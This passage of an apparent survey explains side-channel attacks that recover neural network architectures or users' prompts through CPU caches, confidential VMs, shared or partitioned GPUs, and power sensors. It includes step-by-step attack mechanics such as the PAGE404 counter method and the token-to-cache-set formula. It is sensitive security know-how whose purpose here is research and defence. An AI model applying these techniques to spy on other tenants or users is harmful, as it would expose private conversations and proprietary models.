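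- The host can try to read a guest's memory address. It gets only a fixed pattern, but the read takes a different amount of time if the guest's data are in the cache. The host learns which 64-byte lines the guest has used.

The second technique gives the host much the same information as Flush+Reload, without a shared page. *TDXploit* describes a related attack that also needs no shared page and can target any location in a TDX guest's memory. It recovered an AES key after 8,986 encryptions. A private copy of the matrix library would not stop a malicious host from using these techniques.

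Hornetz and colleagues used their tools to recover an encryption key and the prompts that users sent to language models. They did not try to recover an architecture, but the page list looks well suited to it. Suppose a fully connected layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, with four bytes per weight:

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 64 \text{ megabytes},$$

or 16,384 pages of 4 kilobytes. A layer with 1,024 outputs would use 4,096 pages. A host that could find where one layer's weights end and the next layer's begin would learn the sizes by counting pages. Researchers have recovered networks in a similar way from accelerators by watching traffic to main memory. Block by block, the host would also see how often the library returned to the same data.

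The evidence on AMD's technology concerns secret programs more directly. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) presents an attack in which someone who controls the host single-steps an SEV-SNP virtual machine and recovers the WebAssembly code (a portable form of machine code) inside it. The paper also cites Gast and colleagues, who found that the host could read as many as 228 performance counters while an SEV-SNP guest ran. It concludes that SEV-SNP reduces side channels under the host's control but does not remove them. An attacker who can recover a program's code can probably also recover a network's layers, which are less detailed, although this is an inference from a different kind of program.

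### The vendors' position

Intel replied to Hornetz and colleagues in an April 2026 security announcement, *TDXRay*. Intel says that the attack relies on memory accesses that depend on a secret, and that developers can mitigate it in their own software by following Intel's guidelines.

Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the fragments a language model processes) whose memory accesses do not depend on the text. This is a reasonable defence for prompts, and they consider its overhead acceptable, but they argue that a complete fix requires changes to the hardware.

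Intel's advice is much harder to follow when the architecture is secret, because the developer would have to pad every network to a common shape.

Companies already use confidential virtual machines for language models, and Hornetz and colleagues list projects at Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft's Azure. They have good reason to, because these virtual machines protect users' data and the model's weights from anyone who reads the machine's memory. None of the work cited here shows that they also hide a model's architecture, and the cache attacks on them suggest that they don't.

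### Computing on encrypted data

Liu and Srivastava rejected encrypted computation in 2020 because it was too slow. Another problem is that the usual methods protect the data but not the program that processes it.

With homomorphic encryption, a customer encrypts an image and sends it to the server. The server runs the network on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. The image stays encrypted on the server, but the server normally holds the network itself unencrypted.

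A neighbour who records the server's cache trace would learn nothing about the image, because the server can't branch on data it can't read. But the server still works through the layers in order, and a wider layer still needs more operations. Deep networks also need an occasional slow step, called bootstrapping, to remove the noise that builds up in ciphertexts. An attacker could probably recognise this step and use it as a reference point in the trace.

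The owner of a network could also encrypt the weights before giving them to a cloud company. The company would not know the weights, but its computer would need the size of each layer to multiply the right numbers together.

Secure multi-party computation splits the data between parties. For example, a customer could hide the number 7 by keeping 12 and giving the server −5. To multiply the hidden number by a public constant, each party multiplies its own share by that constant, and the results add up to the right answer. Operations such as multiplying two secret numbers or applying a ReLU to one require the parties to exchange messages.

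In typical protocols for neural networks, both parties follow the same list of steps, so both must know the number, types and sizes of the layers. Delphi, a well-known protocol from 2020, explicitly leaves the architecture public. An operator who adopted such a protocol to hide the architecture from a neighbour would reveal it to every customer.

Even an outsider who saw only the network traffic could learn something about the layers' sizes from the sizes of the messages. If each number takes 8 bytes, one share of a layer's 4,096 outputs occupies 32 kilobytes, and one share of 1,024 outputs occupies 8 kilobytes. Encrypting the messages would not change their sizes. Homomorphic encryption that needs no exchange of messages during the computation avoids this leak.

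### Whether encrypted inference is still too slow

Encrypted inference has become faster since 2020. Two systems from 2025 run BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights that classifies text and does not generate long answers.

| System | Method | Reported time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS (Jiawen Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Homomorphic encryption, with a single exchange between customer and server | 37.3 seconds | GPUs |
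| THOR (Moon and colleagues, 2025) | Homomorphic encryption | 10.43 minutes | One GPU |

The two experiments were run under different conditions, so the table doesn't show which method is better. A GPU runs the same model without encryption in about 10 milliseconds, so the reported times are roughly 4,000 and 60,000 times longer.

A hospital that wants to classify a few confidential records might wait a minute or even ten. A company couldn't run a popular chatbot this way, because large language models have thousands of times as many weights as BERT-base and run once for every token they produce. The objection from 2020 still holds for most services, though it has weakened for small models and users who can wait.

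The slowness of encrypted computation might make the architecture easier to read. BERT-base has 12 layers, so if THOR's time were spread evenly among them, each would last about 52 seconds. An attacker who could detect when one layer ended and the next began would need little timing precision. THOR runs on a GPU, which would hide its arithmetic from an attacker monitoring the CPU's cache, but that protection would come from the GPU, not the encryption.

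### What a GPU hides from the CPU's cache

A separate GPU has its own memory and caches. When a network runs there, its matrices don't pass through the CPU's last-level cache, so they don't leave the traces that Cache Telepathy, GANRED and DeepCache were designed to read.

A program on the CPU still has to send the GPU its instructions, so DeepRecon might still work, as Hong and colleagues expected. An operator who moves a network to a GPU should therefore also give the network a private copy of the framework.

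A customer who rents a whole GPU is fairly well protected from a neighbour on the CPU. Sharing the GPU, or a machine with several GPUs, exposes the model to other forms of the attack.

### Attacks on shared GPUs

MoSConS, also known as *Leaky DNN* (2020), is an early attack on GPUs that programs share by taking turns. The attacker runs several small programs on the victim's GPU. According to a 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues, this gives the attacker regular turns, and so regular samples of how the victim uses the GPU. Neural networks trained on such samples then identify the victim network's layers and their hyperparameters. The attacker also corrects errors by rejecting sequences of layers that don't make sense. The attack was accurate on several families of networks on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

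*Spy in the GPU-box*, by Dutta and colleagues, showed that a cache attack can work even when the attacker and victim use different GPUs. They studied NVIDIA's DGX machines, in which a fast link called NVLink connects several GPUs. A program on one GPU can place data in another's memory and so compete for space in that GPU's L2 cache, which lets an attacker use Prime+Probe remotely. Dutta and colleagues identified which program was running on the other GPU and, in a proof of concept, extracted hyperparameters of a machine learning program. A provider can prevent this by not giving linked GPUs to different customers.

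Compiling a network doesn't seem to protect it on GPUs either. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (*Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, 2024) recovered the order of layers from GPU traces of networks compiled with TVM. Earlier GPU attacks failed on such networks because the compiler merges neighbouring operations. Sun and colleagues trained their attack to recognise the merged operations, much as DeepCache does on a CPU.

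*MoEcho* (2025) describes an attack on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each fragment of text to only a few of them. On an NVIDIA A6000, the attacker reads a large amount of data to clear a shared store of address translations, waits for the model to produce one fragment, then checks which translations have returned. This reveals which experts the model used. The attack aims to learn about users' text rather than the number of layers in the model.

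### Heat and power as a side channel

An attacker may not need to see memory. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recovered facts about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, from a GPU's power and temperature readings. Users without special privileges could get these readings from a standard NVIDIA tool.

They recorded each model for 120 seconds at seven readings a second, or about 840 readings per trace. They then trained a neural network on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. The network identified the model family with 95% accuracy for pretrained language models and 91.25% for vision models. It identified the number of layers and attention heads (the units that relate parts of the input to one another) with 100% accuracy.

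The classifier got its perfect scores on new recordings of models it had already seen, so it only had to pick the right configuration from a short list. Seven readings a second are far too few to distinguish the individual layers of a fast model. An original design would be harder to identify, though many operators use standard ones.

Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that the attack works even when NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides the GPU among customers, because the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip. Their data-centre experiments don't demonstrate this, because they used an A40, which doesn't support MIG. NVIDIA told them that operators should disable these sensor readings when using MIG or confidential computing. Doing so has little downside, since most customers don't need the readings.

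### What partitioning a GPU changes

MIG gives each customer a separate part of the GPU's processing units and memory. It should prevent attacks like MoSConS, because customers no longer take turns on the same units. It is the closest GPU counterpart to giving customers separate ways of a CPU cache, and both defences depend on finding everything that customers still share.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found two such things on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and counters record how often it reads each area. When a count reaches 256, the software moves the data into the GPU's own memory, which the GPU can read faster.

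There is a limited number of counters, and all the MIG partitions share them. An attacker can use this as follows:

1. The attacker reads one of its own pages 254 times, two short of the threshold.
2. The victim runs. If it uses enough memory, its pages take over the counters and the attacker's count is lost.
3. The attacker reads the page twice more. If the page moves, the count survived. If it doesn't, the victim needed the counter.

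This is essentially Prime+Probe with counters in place of cache lines. In the researchers' tests, 360 to 380 other pages were enough to displace a count. The method distinguished ten GPU programs with 94% accuracy, as long as they used the CPU's memory in the ordinary way.

The other shared component is the driver, the software that moves the pages. When a victim gives the driver work to do, the attacker's pages take longer to move. The researchers used these delays to distinguish language models with accuracy of around 90% or higher, and to estimate the number of text fragments a model processed, with an average error of 4.6.

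NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue. It told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that the leak is coarse, and that customers who don't trust one another don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require the victim and attacker to share NVLink. They assume that each customer has a container and that all containers use the same driver. They say this is the strongest isolation available for customers who share this Arm-based module.

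NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since recognising a language model from a known set is very different from recovering the sizes of its layers. But many applications use an existing design, and a coarse leak can be enough to reveal which one.

| Attack | What attacker and victim share | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| MoSConS | One GPU, in turns | Layers and hyperparameters |
| *Spy in the GPU-box* | A machine with linked GPUs | Which program is running, and some hyperparameters |
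| *MoEcho* | One GPU | Which experts handle each fragment of text |
| *Energon* | A GPU whose sensors the attacker can read | Model family, layers and attention heads, from known configurations |
| *PAGE404* | One GH200 in separate MIG partitions, with a common driver | Which known language model is running, and the length of its prompt |

### Confidential GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential mode extends a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. On the H100, the CPU and GPU encrypt all commands and data they send each other, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its NVLink traffic with other GPUs, but the later B100 encrypts both.

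These changes make it harder for the cloud operator to copy the weights or read a prompt, but the layers still differ in size. A host that carries the encrypted commands could presumably see their number, size and timing, and might infer the pattern of the network's layers from them. None of the work cited here tests this on a confidential GPU.

Research on other accelerators often treats the architecture as already known. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) protect a network on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for devices such as cameras, from an attacker who measures the chip's power use or radio emissions. They train several versions of each layer and pick one at random for every input. This protects the weights, but they assume the attacker knows the hyperparameters.

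### Cache attacks on local language models

Many people now run language models on their own computers, where other programs share the CPU's cache. Since 2025, researchers have published several cache attacks on these models that recover text rather than model architecture.

The attack in *I Know What You Said* uses Flush+Reload on the table where a language model looks up each token, or fragment of text. With the llama.cpp framework, the recovered text was on average 94.8% similar to the original for the model's answers and 82.7% similar for users' prompts. The attack works even when a GPU runs the rest of the model, because common frameworks leave the table on the CPU.

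The attacker's program normally opens the model file to share memory with the victim. An attacker who can read that file already has the architecture and weights and does not need the attack to steal them, so the secret in this setting is the user's conversation.

*Detokenization Leaks* describes an attack that doesn't need the model file. A model produces its answer as a series of token numbers, and the CPU looks up the text for each number in a second table. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the shared library code to detect when a look-up is about to happen, then Prime+Probe to see which of the 64 sets in the L1 cache it touches. If each entry in the table takes $E$ bytes, token number $r$ falls in set

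$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{(r \times E) \bmod 4096}{64} \right\rfloor.$$

With 32-byte entries, for example, token 1,000 falls in set 52, and so does token 1,128. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would put about 2,000 in each set. An attacker therefore learns little from a single observation, and a classifier identified fewer than 1% of tokens from one trace. But the attacker can use a language model to find a sentence that fits the whole series. On a collection of ordinary conversations, a judging model rated 56% to 87% of the reconstructed answers as equivalent to the originals, depending on the set-up.

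The researchers found the last-level cache too large and slow to monitor during such a short look-up, so the attacker has to run on the same physical core as the victim. Their attack works without knowledge of the model's architecture and doesn't reveal it, because the table lies outside the network's layers.

Other attacks have the same target. Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts from inside a TDX virtual machine, with average similarity scores of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. *Spill The Beans* (2025) presents another CPU cache attack that leaks tokens. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes one on systems that save time by skipping parts of a model. Which parts they skip can depend on the text.

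### Whether anyone has recovered a large transformer

None of the cache attacks cited here has recovered the architecture of a large transformer. The closest results come from *Energon* and *PAGE404*, which use power readings and delays in moving memory to identify a model from a set the attacker has already studied. The cache attacks that recovered layer sizes targeted image classifiers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists threats to transformers as a direction for future research.

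The gap has ordinary causes. Companies run their largest models on GPUs, where an attacker monitoring the CPU's cache can't observe them. People who run models on CPUs mostly download public ones, whose architectures are already known.

A large transformer on a shared CPU would probably leak information. A model with 8 billion weights at half a byte each takes up 4 gigabytes, and the CPU has to read nearly all of it to produce each token. At 50 gigabytes per second, this takes about 80 milliseconds. The attack in *I Know What You Said* already uses this regular timing to remove noise, and an attacker could also use it to estimate the model's size in memory. That size alone would not determine the number of weights, since 4 billion weights at one byte each would take just as long to read.

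Finding the layers would require more detailed measurements, but the attacker would have plenty of time to take them. If the model has 32 similar layers, each runs for about 2.5 milliseconds, so an attacker who measures every 5,000 cycles on a 4-gigahertz processor would get 2,000 measurements per layer. Because the layers are nearly identical, the attacker would need to work out only one and count the repeats.

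The way transformers generate text could make this difficult. For each new token, the CPU multiplies each weight matrix by a single column of numbers and uses each weight only once, so there is little reason to divide the work into the reusable blocks that Cache Telepathy counts. But the model processes a prompt many tokens at a time, which involves large matrix multiplications, so an attacker would do better to record that phase. Someone could test this now by running GANRED or DeepCache against an open language model on a CPU while it processes a long prompt.
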